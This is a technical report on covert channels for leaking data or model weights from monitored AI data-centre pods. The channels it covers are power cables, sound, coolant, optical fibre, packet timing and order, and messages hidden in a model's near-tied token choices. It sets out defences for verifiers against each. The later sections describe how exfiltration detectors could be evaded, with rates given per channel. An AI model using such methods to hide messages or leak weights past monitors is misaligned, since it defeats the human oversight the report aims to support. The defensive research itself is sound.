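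The totals assume that each cable carries a different message. Added hardware could arrange this, but software might not be able to. The pod has eight cables per rack, and if the supplies in a rack share the load, a change in the load would appear on all eight at once. Software would then have only eight separate channels, one per rack. Together they could carry 80 kb/s at 0 dB or about 530 kb/s at 20 dB through a 10 kHz passband, which is still at least 16 times the cap.

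MIRI proposes injecting noise into the cables, which it expects to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second. The margin is small, because the cap allows each cable only 78 bits per second.

### Batteries and steadier loads

Another way to protect the passband is to keep the pod's power draw from the mains constant, so that software cannot send data by varying its workload. A battery or capacitor can help by storing energy when the load is low and releasing it when the load is high.

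Smoothing out fast power swings takes little energy storage. If the load alternates evenly between two levels that differ by *P* watts, completing *f* cycles a second, keeping the mains power constant takes *P*/(4*f*) joules of storage. The 78-kilowatt swing from the earlier example would need about 19 joules at 1 kHz, 1.9 kilojoules at 10 Hz and 19 kilojoules at 1 Hz. Newer GPUs draw more power than the A100 and would need proportionally more storage.

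If storage removed every load signal above 10 Hz, each cable would have only about 10 Hz of bandwidth left. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, all 64 cables together could carry 4.3 kb/s, just under the cap. Storage complements a filter well because it acts on the frequencies that the filter has to let through.

Ji and colleagues recommend batteries, supercapacitors and better filters, but they did not test them as defences. Their measurements of an ordinary UPS are discouraging, because the fast swings in GPU power increased the ripple in its internal voltage from 0.45% to 2.82%, and the UPS passed on part of the disturbance at lower frequencies. To work as a defence, a storage unit would need a controller designed to keep the power drawn from the mains constant.

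Existing energy storage does not always hide slow swings in load either. Alexakis and colleagues made several processor nodes of a leading supercomputer switch between high and low load once a second. In a laboratory about a kilometre away, connected to the same substation, the mains voltage rose and fell by 0.2 volts in the same rhythm, even though the supercomputer reportedly had batteries and flywheels to steady its supply.

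A signal that slow can't carry much data. With 10 Hz of bandwidth and a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, the capacity would be about 100 b/s. An operator could still use it to send a 1,000-token answer, compressed to 1.5 bits per token, every 15 seconds. The channel would need no receiver on the site, and a barrier around the building would have to guard against it.

The companies that build large AI clusters already want steadier loads, because thousands of GPUs training one model tend to start and stop work together, which strains the grid. Ji and colleagues mention that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA have jointly developed remedies, including software changes, power smoothing on the GPUs themselves and energy storage in the rack. Alexakis and colleagues criticise an industry method that reshapes the GPU's power draw, because it wastes a lot of energy. Neither paper measures how well these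 features would suppress a hidden signal.

Alexakis and colleagues propose scheduling training jobs to level the load. They would slow some jobs slightly so that all repeat at matching rates, then delay some so that one job's peaks coincide with another's troughs. In their model of a data centre, the total load swings by 58% of its average when one training job uses all the computing capacity. When many unrelated jobs share the capacity, the swing is 12%, which makes the signal about 14 dB weaker.

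Scheduling and GPU smoothing suit an honest operator that wants to hide its work from outsiders. They offer a verifier little protection, because a dishonest operator controls the schedule and can turn off the smoothing to transmit data. Storage in the rack has the same weakness if the operator can change its settings. A verifier would need to control the last converter before the cable leaves the pod and make sure the operator had attached nothing to the cable beyond it.

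## Can sound, coolant, heat or hidden fibre carry data out?

Ordinary servers can leak a lot of data by radio and through their power cables, but much less by sound or heat. In published tests, computers without loudspeakers have sent less than 100 b/s this way, which is less than a fiftieth of the 5 kb/s that MIRI would tolerate from a pod. An operator can send data much faster by planting its own hardware. Ultrasonic transducers can send 180 kb/s across a room, and one hidden optical fibre could carry a 70-billion-parameter model out of the pod in under two seconds.

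### What unmodified servers can send

A cooling fan hums at a frequency of *nR*/60 hertz, where *n* is the number of blades and *R* is the speed in revolutions per minute. A seven-blade fan at 1,000 revolutions per minute hums at about 117 Hz. Software can change the fan's speed, which changes the pitch and loudness of the hum. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) sent up to 900 bits an hour this way from a desktop to a phone. The rate is low because the fan takes time to change speed.

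Hard drives and power supplies respond faster. *DiskFiltration* (2016) reports sending 180 bits a minute through the noise of a drive's moving parts. In *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020), a program switched the processor between working and idling thousands of times a second, which made the transformers and capacitors in the power supply vibrate.

Fans also shake the surface the computer stands on. In *AiR-ViBeR* (2020), a phone on the same table read data from these vibrations, but the researchers had wired a small extra computer to the fan to control its speed.

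Heat is slower still. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists earlier covert channels, including BitWhisper, in which one computer sent data by warming its neighbour's temperature sensors. BitWhisper carried only 1 to 8 bits an hour, because a computer takes minutes to warm up and cool down.

The last column of the table gives the time to send a 1,000-token answer, compressed to 1.5 bits per token.

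| Source | Sender | Distance | Rate | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *POWER-SUPPLaY* | Power supply of a desktop | 60 cm | 60 b/s | 25 seconds |
| *POWER-SUPPLaY* | Power supply of another desktop | 6 m | 5 b/s | 5 minutes |
| *DiskFiltration* | Hard drive | Up to 2 m | 3 b/s | 8 minutes |
| *AiR-ViBeR* | Fan, through a table | 1.4 m | 0.5 b/s | 50 minutes |
| Guri and colleagues | Fan, through air | Up to 8 m | Up to 0.25 b/s | 100 minutes |
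| BitWhisper, cited by Choi and colleagues | Heat from a processor | Neighbouring computer | Up to 8 bits an hour | 8 days |

A server would probably do worse than these desktops. The one server in *POWER-SUPPLaY* gave a signal only 10 to 20 dB above the noise at 20 cm, compared with 30 to 35 dB for the two best desktops. The researchers left it out of their data tests. A machine room is also much louder than an office. Even at the desktop's 60 b/s, an operator would need 84 power supplies to exceed the cap, each with its own microphone and no interference from the others.

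A verifier could therefore ignore these channels for the main servers. In the auditing room, however, the operator can tolerate almost no leakage. A power supply sending 60 b/s could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about four seconds.

### Ultrasound in air

Purpose-built devices are thousands of times faster. In *Indoor Airborne Ultrasonic Wireless Communication Using OFDM Methods*, Jiang and Wright (2017) used a commercial transducer about 4 cm across to send 180 kb/s over 6 metres and 45 kb/s over 11 metres. A smaller prototype working at higher frequencies reached 800 kb/s, but only over 0.7 metres, because air absorbs high frequencies strongly. Jiang and Wright detected no errors at these ranges.

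The test conditions were very favourable. The laboratory had no detectable ultrasonic background noise, and the researchers aligned the transducers with a laser. Each transmission lasted only 90 milliseconds, the longest signal their generator could store. On the faster link, the transmitter and receiver drifted out of sync, and correcting this would reduce the data rate from 800 to 720 kb/s.

Fans and power supplies in a data centre would add ultrasonic noise, but an operator could fix the transducers permanently in perfect alignment. The equipment could also be improved. At the signal-to-noise ratios that Jiang and Wright measured, the Shannon–Hartley limit is about 235 kb/s for the slower link and 1.6 Mb/s for the faster one.

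A metal panel blocks airborne sound very well because sound reflects wherever acoustic impedance (a material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it) changes sharply. MIRI puts the ratio of steel's impedance to air's at roughly 100,000 to 1, so only about 1/25,000 of the sound power crosses each surface. The sound loses 44 dB entering the panel and another 44 dB leaving it, or 88 dB in total.

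This calculation suits a thick plate better than the 1 mm sheet in MIRI's design. A thin sheet moves as a whole when sound pushes on it, and the sound loss through it depends on the sheet's weight and the frequency. The standard approximation gives a loss of about 70 dB at 50 kHz and 85 dB at 300 kHz. Even so, a closed sheet would reduce both of Jiang and Wright's links to less than 1 b/s.

The openings are a bigger problem, because a honeycomb vent stops radio waves but not sound, which can travel down a tube of any width. MIRI relies on bends to weaken the sound and expects each right-angle turn to remove 15 to 25 dB. If each of two turns removed 15 dB, the 0.7-metre link could still carry about 75 kb/s. The 15 to 25 dB estimate also comes from a formula for sound bending around the edge of a barrier in the open, whereas the hard walls of a metal duct reflect sound around the corner. A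 defender would do well to line the duct with sound-absorbing foam and measure the result.

### Sound through metal and floors

Metal carries ultrasound much better than air does. Li, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *An Optimal Design Method for Improving the Efficiency of Ultrasonic Wireless Power*, explain that the ceramic discs that produce ultrasound have an acoustic impedance close to that of metal, so little sound reflects where the disc meets the metal. Engineers use such discs to send data out of sealed containers without drilling a hole.

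| What the sound crossed | Rate | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| 63.5 mm of steel | 17.37 Mb/s | MIRI |
| Steel, water, steel | 4 Mb/s | MIRI |
| 50 mm of aluminium | 2 Mb/s | MIRI |
| 70 mm of steel | 436 kb/s | Li and colleagues |
| Two 5 mm steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them | 19.2 kb/s | MIRI |

The hardware can be small and need no battery. Li and colleagues sent 38 watts of power along with 10 kb/s of data through 11 mm of stainless steel. Embedded Computing Design's *TDK Shows Off Wireless Data and Power Transfer through Metal* describes a commercial device of 14 by 11 mm that sends up to 10 kb/s, twice the cap for a whole pod, through as much as 50 mm of metal.

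These links all sent sound straight through a flat wall, from a disc on one side to a disc on the other, with gel or glue to keep air out from between the discs and the wall. None of the experiments tested a path from one rack to another, where the signal would have to pass through bolts, painted joints, rack feet and concrete.

Joints should weaken the highest frequencies most. A film of air one micrometre thick between two flat steel surfaces weakens a 1 MHz signal by about 59 dB but a 10 kHz signal by only 19 dB. A real joint blocks less, because the surfaces touch in places and the bolts conduct sound. Joints barely weaken very low frequencies. In *AiR-ViBeR*, vibrations at 43 Hz reached every measuring point on two adjacent tables, and also reached one of the two cabinets next to them.

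The megabit rates in the table depend on frequencies that a bolted joint would largely block. But a path with only 10 kHz of bandwidth, and a signal only as strong as the noise, could still carry 10 kb/s, so a verifier can't assume that the joints alone are enough.

MIRI calls it trivial to defend against this by leaving air between the racks and putting vibration mounts under them. A mount is a spring or rubber block on which the rack can bounce at a natural frequency *f*₀. At a much higher frequency *f*, an ideal mount passes only a fraction (*f*₀/*f*)² of the movement. With *f*₀ at 10 Hz, it would weaken a 43 Hz fan vibration by about 25 dB and a 1 kHz signal by 80 dB. Real mounts work less well at high frequencies, where the spring itself carries sound.

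Any rigid connection between the rack and its surroundings defeats the mount. An earthquake bolt would do this, and a stiff pipe or heavy power cable might too. Fitting mounts under racks that are already full and connected would also take more work than "trivial" suggests.

The enclosure wall could also carry data out by vibrating. *Side Channels* describes laser microphones, which detect a surface's vibrations from the light it reflects. A transducer pressed against the inside of the wall could make the metal vibrate, and a laser microphone in the corridor could read the signal. A second panel, separated from the wall by an air gap, would block this. The racks should not touch the wall either.

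The operator may also have built the floor, and could have cast transducers into the concrete. According to *Side Channels*, the United States had to abandon a new embassy building in Moscow after finding large numbers of microphones in the structure. Transducers in concrete would be similarly hard to remove, which is a good reason to isolate the racks from the floor without first proving that it contains none.

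### Sound in the coolant

The servers' cooling pipes have to cross the perimeter, and both the pipes and the water inside them carry sound. The acoustic impedance of steel is only about 30 times that of water, so sound loses about 9 dB crossing between them, compared with 44 dB between steel and air. Pure water absorbs only about 0.2 dB per metre at 1 MHz.

*On Distributed Sensing and Adversarial Localization of Narrowband Acoustic Sources* (2026) discusses a related threat to underwater data centres. A tone at the right frequency can pass from the water through a sealed metal vessel and cause read and write errors in the hard drives inside. In principle, software could detect those errors and use an ordinary drive as a very slow receiver.

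The two water experiments in the table sent sound across a layer of water, not along a pipe. A long pipe adds echoes, bends, valves, flexible hoses and pump noise. MIRI acknowledges that there are few strong case studies, but it expects the capacity to be far above hundreds of bits per second. Water absorbs little sound, so a defender should assume that planted transducers could exceed the cap.

### Electrical signals in the coolant

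Cooling water also conducts electricity, though poorly. A hidden transmitter could apply a small changing voltage to the water, and a sensitive receiver could detect it further along the pipe.

MIRI estimates what a column of water 2 metres long and 1 cm² in cross-section could carry. At a typical conductivity for treated coolant, its resistance is about 20 million ohms. Thermal noise in that resistance comes to roughly 200 microvolts over a bandwidth of 100 kHz. A 10-millivolt signal is 50 times larger, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB. The capacity is then

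*C* = 100,000 × log₂(1 + 10^3.4) ≈ 1.13 Mb/s

MIRI gives a rate of 1.5 Mb/s, which would require a ratio of about 45 dB. Both figures are estimates, and MIRI cites no experiment that tested them.

The bandwidth is more doubtful than the arithmetic. Water in a hose forms a capacitor with any grounded metal nearby, which diverts fast signals to ground. A limit of 100 kHz implies a capacitance of only 0.08 picofarads, but 2 metres of hose next to a metal rack could easily have tens of picofarads. With 50 picofarads spread along the hose, a rough calculation gives about 100 kb/s. That is a tenth of the corrected estimate but still 20 times the cap, and the transmitter could raise the rate by using more than 10 millivolts.

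This channel is easy to block. MIRI would ground both the water and the metal pipes to the enclosure wall. Inside a grounded metal pipe, a voltage in the water fades by about 42 dB per pipe diameter, so in theory a 10 cm section of pipe 2 cm wide would weaken the signal by about 200 dB. The metal has to touch the water, so a plastic lining or a layer of scale would stop this from working. An inspector could check the section by applying a test voltage on one side and measuring on the other.

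### Could the water fall through air?

Grounding does not stop sound, so MIRI suggests interrupting the water by letting it fall freely into a tank inside the enclosure. Sound loses about 30 dB passing from water into air and another 30 dB passing back. A transparent tank would let anyone see whether a cable or fibre ran through it. The stream would have to break into separate drops, because an unbroken stream still conducts sound and electricity. The tank must also not carry vibration from one pipe to the other.

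Liquid cooling normally uses a closed loop under pressure, but water that falls through an open space loses its pressure, so another pump has to restore it. If a pod gives off a megawatt of heat and warms the water by 10°C, the loop needs about 24 litres a second. Raising that flow to 3 bar takes around 7 kilowatts, plus pump losses, which is less than 1% of the pod's power. A tank with one minute's supply would hold 1.4 cubic metres. Both the incoming and outgoing pipes need a break.

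So the energy needed is modest, but the effect on the water is more serious. Falling water picks up bubbles, which interfere with pumps and cooling, and oxygen, which corrodes metal. Dust and microbes could clog the narrow channels that carry water over the chips. Filling the tank with nitrogen instead of air would keep out the oxygen but not the bubbles. An incorrect water level could flood the enclosure or leave the chips without cooling.

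The break would be better placed on the building's side of a heat exchanger. Many liquid-cooled data centres already have one, in which thin metal plates separate the clean water in the racks from the building's water. If the exchanger stood inside the enclosure, the rack loop could stay closed and pressurised, and only the less delicate building water would have to fall through air. The plates would also stop anyone from running a fibre through the water from one loop to the other.

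The heat exchanger can't replace the water break, because sound passes easily through thin metal between two bodies of water. The steel-water-steel link that carried 4 Mb/s crossed similar boundaries. MIRI doesn't report testing a water break in a working cooling system, and such a test would be worth doing before anyone designs a data centre around the idea.

### Visible light

Software can make some indicator lamps flash thousands of times a second, so light can carry data quickly, but the speed depends on the method. Choi and colleagues signalled through the visible state of a USB mouse at only 1 b/s, because their program had to disable and re-enable the mouse for each change.

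Sheet metal blocks all light. Light passes straight through honeycomb vents, so the bends in the air ducts help here too. Shiny duct walls could reflect some light around the corners, but matt black paint would absorb most of it.

### Undeclared fibre

An optical fibre is far more dangerous than any of the channels above. MIRI mentions transceivers that send 400 gigabits per second, 80 million times its cap. A jammer's noise doesn't reach the light inside the glass, and a metal wall can't stop a fibre that passes through a pinhole.

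Since a fibre can hide in almost anything solid, the defender has to interrupt every object that crosses the perimeter, or know what is inside it. A fibre could run in the insulation of a power cable, the wall of a coolant hose, or beside the declared fibres in a network cable. The verifier could supply the short section of each cable and pipe that passes through the wall. For power, this section could be a bare metal bar in a locked box, with no insulation to hide a fibre.

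A fibre could also come up through the floor. MIRI would put a plate of tempered glass under each rack, with a metal plate on top to block radio signals. The glass shatters if somebody drills into it, which reveals tampering after installation. Inspectors would still have to look for a fibre that was already inside the rack.

### A declared fibre as a microphone

Even a fibre that the verifier knows about can pick up sound. In distributed acoustic sensing, an instrument at one end sends pulses of laser light down the fibre and records the faint reflections from tiny imperfections in the glass. Vibration stretches the fibre and changes the reflections, whose arrival time shows where the vibration occurred. *A dual bistatic optical forward transceiver configuration* (Grythe and Håkegård, 2025) gives a range of about 50 km and reports that others have used the technique to receive data sent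 by underwater sound.

The instrument normally waits for one pulse's reflections to return before it sends the next, so a longer fibre lowers the highest frequency it can detect. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second. At one pulse per round trip, 50 km of fibre can detect sound up to about 1 kHz, and 1 km up to 50 kHz.

In *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) eavesdropped on a room through a telecommunications fibre. MIRI infers a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 dB from their experiment. Combined with the 50 kHz bandwidth of a commercial instrument that MIRI cites, this gives a capacity of about 415 kb/s. MIRI thinks a transmitter touching the fibre could avoid some 30 dB of loss in the air, which would raise the capacity to about 0.9 Mb/s. Nobody has measured data at that rate over such a link, and the bandwidth and signal-to-noise ratio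 were not taken from the same system.

*Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* reports that bare fibre was not sensitive enough to airborne sound, so the researchers attached a device to improve the pickup. Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* that pickup also depends on how firmly the fibre, its cable and the surroundings are in contact. A loose cable that touches no part of the rack would pick up much less.

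An operator would therefore need a planted transducer to get a high rate from this channel. Fans or power supplies alone would send only a few bits per second through the fibre. But the receiving instrument could be kilometres away, and Awwad and colleagues describe a form of sensing that shares a fibre with ordinary data traffic. The operator could use the tapped cable itself, and the recorded packets would look normal. To prevent this, the verifier can convert the light to an electrical signal and back at the perimeter, so that no light from outside reaches the fibre inside.

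## Can data leave through the tapped link without being recorded?

A tap that hashes only the contents of packets does not record their timing, order, headers or the kind of light that carried them. An operator could use any of these to send a second message along the tapped cable. A device that rewrites outgoing traffic could remove most such messages, but data could still leave hidden in the model's answers. The tap records those answers in full, but someone reading them would notice nothing odd. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mb/s this way, far more than the few kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate from each pod.

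### Timing, headers and light

The simplest timing channel encodes data in the gaps between packets, with a long gap for a one and a short gap for a zero. When ordinary software creates the gaps, a network monitor can often detect the pattern.

Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon (2014), in *PHY Covert Channels*, hid a message in the gaps between packets on a 10 Gb/s Ethernet link. They controlled every bit on the link, each lasting 100 picoseconds, so they could vary the gaps by less than a microsecond, which is too little for software to detect. The message crossed nine routing hops and thousands of miles of a research network, alongside other traffic, at 81 kb/s with fewer than 10% of its bits wrong. Even at a 10% error rate, about 43 kb/s would remain after error correction, more than eight times MIRI's cap for a pod.

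A sender can encode extra data in a packet's header, which holds the packet's destination and the information needed to put the data back in order, because the sender chooses some of the header's values. For example, a server that opens a connection picks a port number, usually from 28,232 options, so the choice can carry almost 15 bits. Each side also picks a 32-bit number from which to start counting the bytes it sends. At 1,000 new connections a second, that number alone could carry 32 kb/s.

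Xing, Kang and Chen explain in *NetWarden* that a defender can overwrite packet fields that nobody uses. Changing a connection's starting sequence number is harder, because the defender must also adjust the number in every later packet or the connection breaks. The hardest fields to clean are those that vary for legitimate reasons, such as the one for how much data a computer has room to receive.

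The light in a fibre can carry hidden data alongside the declared signal. Many links use bright pulses for ones and dim pulses for zeros, and use no other property of the light. A sender could hide data by varying the light's polarisation (the direction in which the wave vibrates) or phase (the wave's position in its cycle), or by making tiny changes in brightness. The sender could also add a second laser at another wavelength, which might carry as much data as the declared signal. A glass splitter doesn't remove these hidden signals, because it sends a copy of the light to the tap and lets the original continue unchanged.

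Optical-electrical-optical conversion removes these signals. A detector turns the light into an electric current, a circuit reads each pulse as a one or a zero, and a new laser sends the result. The original light stops at the detector, so its polarisation, phase, extra wavelengths and slight variations in brightness are lost. Some long-distance links also use phase and polarisation for the declared data, so the converter on those links has to decode all of the data before sending it on.

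Conversion preserves the ones and zeros, including any message in the headers. A simple converter that sends each pulse on as soon as it arrives also preserves the gaps between packets. To remove a timing channel, the device has to store the packets and release them at times set by its own clock.

### What outsiders can learn

Packet timing and size also leak information unintentionally. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of the packets. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell from this traffic that a user was asking about money laundering. They sent 28 models many versions of the question, mixed with 11,716 unrelated ones, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart.

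On a scale where guessing gets about 50% and a perfect classifier gets 100%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives the threshold for those 17 as 98%, but its results table lists only 12 models above that. Packet sizes revealed much more than timing. Classifiers that used only timing averaged about 70%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, for 17 models, the eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

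Microsoft says that it, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI have deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of an answer, and Mistral made a similar change. In McDonald and Bar Or's test, this padding lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk with the padding in place. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most of the models in the test, but not for GPT-4o mini. Injecting dummy packets helped moderately but doubled or tripled the traffic.

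*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports a timing leak inside the processor. Recent Intel server chips have a unit for multiplying matrices, which powers down in stages when idle. Waking it can delay an instruction by up to 20,000 clock cycles. A program on the same processor core can time its own instructions to work out whether another program used the unit recently.

That can reveal private data, because some models do less work when their confidence in an answer is high, and it tends to be higher for data they were trained on. Kalyanapu and colleagues could tell with 81% accuracy whether an input had been in a transformer's training data. In a model that sends text to different "expert" subnetworks, they identified the chosen expert every time. Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the worst variants. The researchers' preferred remedy, switching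 the unit off whenever the core changes programs, raises power use by 2 to 12%.

Releasing packets at a constant rate and size would protect against eavesdroppers on the network in both cases. On a 2 GHz processor, 20,000 cycles last only 10 microseconds, which a buffer of several milliseconds would hide. *NetShaper* describes a separate box that shapes traffic this way and puts a mathematical limit on what an observer can learn. Such a box suits an honest operator protecting its customers, but a verifier needs one that the operator can't reprogram.

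### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose such a box, the Secure Gateway Device, which sits at the edge of the data centre, where the traffic is unencrypted. It is an active warden, an idea that goes back to a 1984 puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. In the puzzle, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads, and an active warden also rewrites the letters.

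Before any packet arrives, the operator and the verifier generate random numbers together. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for example by sending a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. If at least one side chose at random, the result is random and neither side can steer it. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait, and use them in strict order.

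When a packet arrives, the gateway replaces each header value that the sender could have chosen. It sets padding to zero and fills fields such as port numbers and starting counts with the shared random numbers. Values set by a fixed rule would be easier to check, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. To translate replies, the gateway keeps a table of the original and replacement values, which takes about 200 bytes per connection. Cankaya and colleagues work out this translation for ports and starting counts, and other fields would need similar tables.

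The gateway then holds the packets in a buffer and sends them out on a fixed schedule. It uses its own laser, so it also performs the optical conversion.

A processor owned by the verifier hashes the packet contents, and the operator checks the outgoing hashes through a passive splitter. The operator controls a second re-timing stage on that link to keep the processor from hiding a message in the timing of the hashes. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this stage has not altered the hashes. Both sides can also check whether the gateway used the agreed random numbers. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both have to trust that the splitters are only glass, with no hidden electronics.

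The hashes could leak data to the verifier. A hash can't be reversed, but a verifier could hash likely texts and look for a match. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could read every answer using a table of about 200,000 entries. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip built for Bitcoin mining could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest at least ten tokens per hash, and hashing 100 packets together would prevent this.

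This design treats all traffic as suspect. NetWarden (Xing et al., 2020) instead delays only suspicious connections, to avoid slowing down the rest. It finds them by comparing the gaps between packets with examples of normal traffic, and it assumes that the device itself is trustworthy. Under an AI agreement, the operator would produce the "normal" examples. Existing detectors are also not robust across different applications and kinds of traffic, according to Li and Song's *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts* (2026).

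### What the gateway would still let through

Even with a fixed schedule, the operator can choose how many packets to send in each time window. A 100 Gb/s link carries a billion bits in a 10 ms window, or about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes each. The operator's choice of how many to send can therefore encode about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000). With 100 windows a second, the rate is 1.9 kb/s.

This rate is below MIRI's cap for a single pod, but a large site has several links. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second and 200 bytes per token, 200,000 GPUs would fill at least seven links, which together could leak about 13 kb/s. Lengthening the window to 100 ms would cut the rate per link to about 230 b/s, because the packet count carries only about 23 bits per window, but users would wait longer for their answers.

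The order of the packets can carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million different orders, which encodes almost 22 bits, more than the packet count of a full window can carry. If 1,000 connections share the link, the choice of which one sends the next packet carries about 10 bits. At 62.5 million packets a second, the total is over 600 Mb/s. The operator's own equipment can sit directly outside the gateway and read the order before the internet could scramble it.

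The gateway would close both channels by sending a fixed number of packets per connection in every window, in an order it chose itself. The operator could then signal only by opening and closing connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to carry much less data but give no figure. The remaining data rate may still be too high. If the operator could choose in which of 100 windows a connection closed, each closing would carry up to 6.6 bits, and 1,000 closings a second would carry up to 6.6 kb/s. The gateway could reduce this by closing connections only at set times.

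The operator could also signal through fake hardware failures, by cutting an answer short and blaming a broken GPU. Data from Meta's training of Llama 3 suggest one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 96 a day at a site with 200,000 GPUs. If an answer can have up to 8,000 tokens, the point at which it stops carries at most 13 bits. The total is about 1 kb a day, enough to send a 256-bit key in five hours. The choice of which answer to cut could also carry information, but another 17 bits per failure would raise the total to only about 3 kb a day. The verifier could watch for unusual failure rates, or the gateway could add false failures of its own.

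The gateway also can't remove data hidden in packet contents that nobody can verify, such as temperature readings. If 200,000 GPUs each reported their temperature once a second and the operator could invent the last digit, those digits could carry about 660 kb/s. Cankaya and colleagues would handle this with rules on what diagnostics may leave the site. The tap records these packets, so an auditor could check whether the operator obeyed the rules.

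### Messages hidden in the model's answers

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using random numbers. If the operator records the seed that generated those numbers, the verifier can run the model again and should get the same answer, though in practice a few tokens usually differ.

Outputs can differ because a computer rounds the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. GPU software changes the order depending on, for example, how many requests it is processing together. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. If a verifier tolerates such differences, the operator can hide a message in the output by deliberately choosing between nearly tied tokens.

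Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that checking answers in this way could hold the hidden data in one 30-billion-parameter model below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. That maximum is about 17 bits per token, so Cankaya and colleagues assume a leak of 0.1 bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per GPU per second, 200,000 GPUs could leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leave the site in under three days. A single pod of 576 GPUs could leak 115 kb/s, or 23 times MIRI's cap. These worst-case figures assume that every GPU is busy serving users and that the operator controls every answer.

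| Hidden channel | Possible rate | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets per window | 1.9 kb/s per link | Fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets | Over 600 Mb/s per link | Fixed order |
| Faked failures | About 1 kb a day per site | Failure statistics, added false failures |
| Model answers | About 40 Mb/s per site | Exact replay |

Better statistics can narrow the gap. For each check, *DiFR* (2025) tests whether honest rounding could explain the mismatches. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured how common honest mismatches are in four open models. Between 0.4 and 1.75% of tokens differed on replay, and 41 to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch, which is too many for a verifier to investigate them all.

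Their method instead measures how close each mismatch was to a tie and adds up the evidence over many answers. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic stays similar to the honest traffic used to calibrate it. When the sender did not know the random numbers, the method caught it after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model.

An operator runs the software that picks the tokens, so it would know the random numbers and could confine its message to near-ties. Against this strategy, the method caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B in every simulated run of 250 answers. It never caught a leak of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest mismatches are more common. Across 200,000 GPUs, that leak would total 12 Mb/s. Watching for longer might help, but no such test can catch a sender whose mismatches look exactly like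 honest ones.

### Replaying the computation exactly

If the verifier could reproduce every rounding error, it would not have to tolerate any mismatch. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whether this is possible with ordinary software on rented NVIDIA GPUs. He got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the following stayed the same:

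- the type of GPU
- the model's weights and number format
- the way the model was divided among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together

Results from different cards of the same type agreed. Most items on the list rarely change, so the operator would mainly have to record one extra number per step, the batch size.

The exception was software in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run and can't be reproduced. Cankaya traced the problem to certain code for models compressed into small integers. For one of these models, a different version of the code gave repeatable results.

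He also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. A verifier could use it to check answers without owning or trusting the same kind of GPU. When running a small Qwen model, the program exactly matched the main feed-forward calculation on four types of NVIDIA GPU. It also matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test of the attention calculation. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, although these did give identical results when he ran them repeatedly on GPUs.

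The verifier needs to check only a sample, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 answers a day, each 6,000 tokens long including its question, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would take about three server processors, and imitating the GPU's rounding would take at least ten times as many. Checking 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens a day would take thousands of processors.

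Checking only a sample of answers leaves a small gap. A site with 200,000 GPUs could produce about 670,000 answers a second at 600 tokens each. If the operator replaced one answer in a million with hidden data, at the maximum of 17 bits per token, it would leak about 7 kb/s. One day's checks would almost certainly miss this, but a year of them would have about a 69% chance of finding a false answer. Even with this gap, exact replay would cut the leak from megabits to kilobits per second.

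The operator must also not control the random numbers. If it could choose the seed, it could try many seeds and keep one whose answer carried the message it wanted to send, and the replay would still match perfectly. The seeds could instead come from the gateway's joint random numbers.

Batch size creates a similar problem. An operator could run a step with two different batch sizes, keep whichever result favoured the token it wanted, and record that batch size truthfully. Software whose results don't depend on batch size would prevent this. Cankaya reports that one such version, from Thinking Machines Lab, ran about 20% slower, while the developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for its own. But he also points out that a verifier could then no longer tell the batch size from the answers. The verifier may therefore lose a way to detect secret requests slipped into the batch, which can show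 up as a mismatch between the answers and the recorded batch size.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the gateway would add enough noise to the model's probabilities to drown out the rounding errors, then pick the token itself. The idea is untested, but they estimate that the round trip would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

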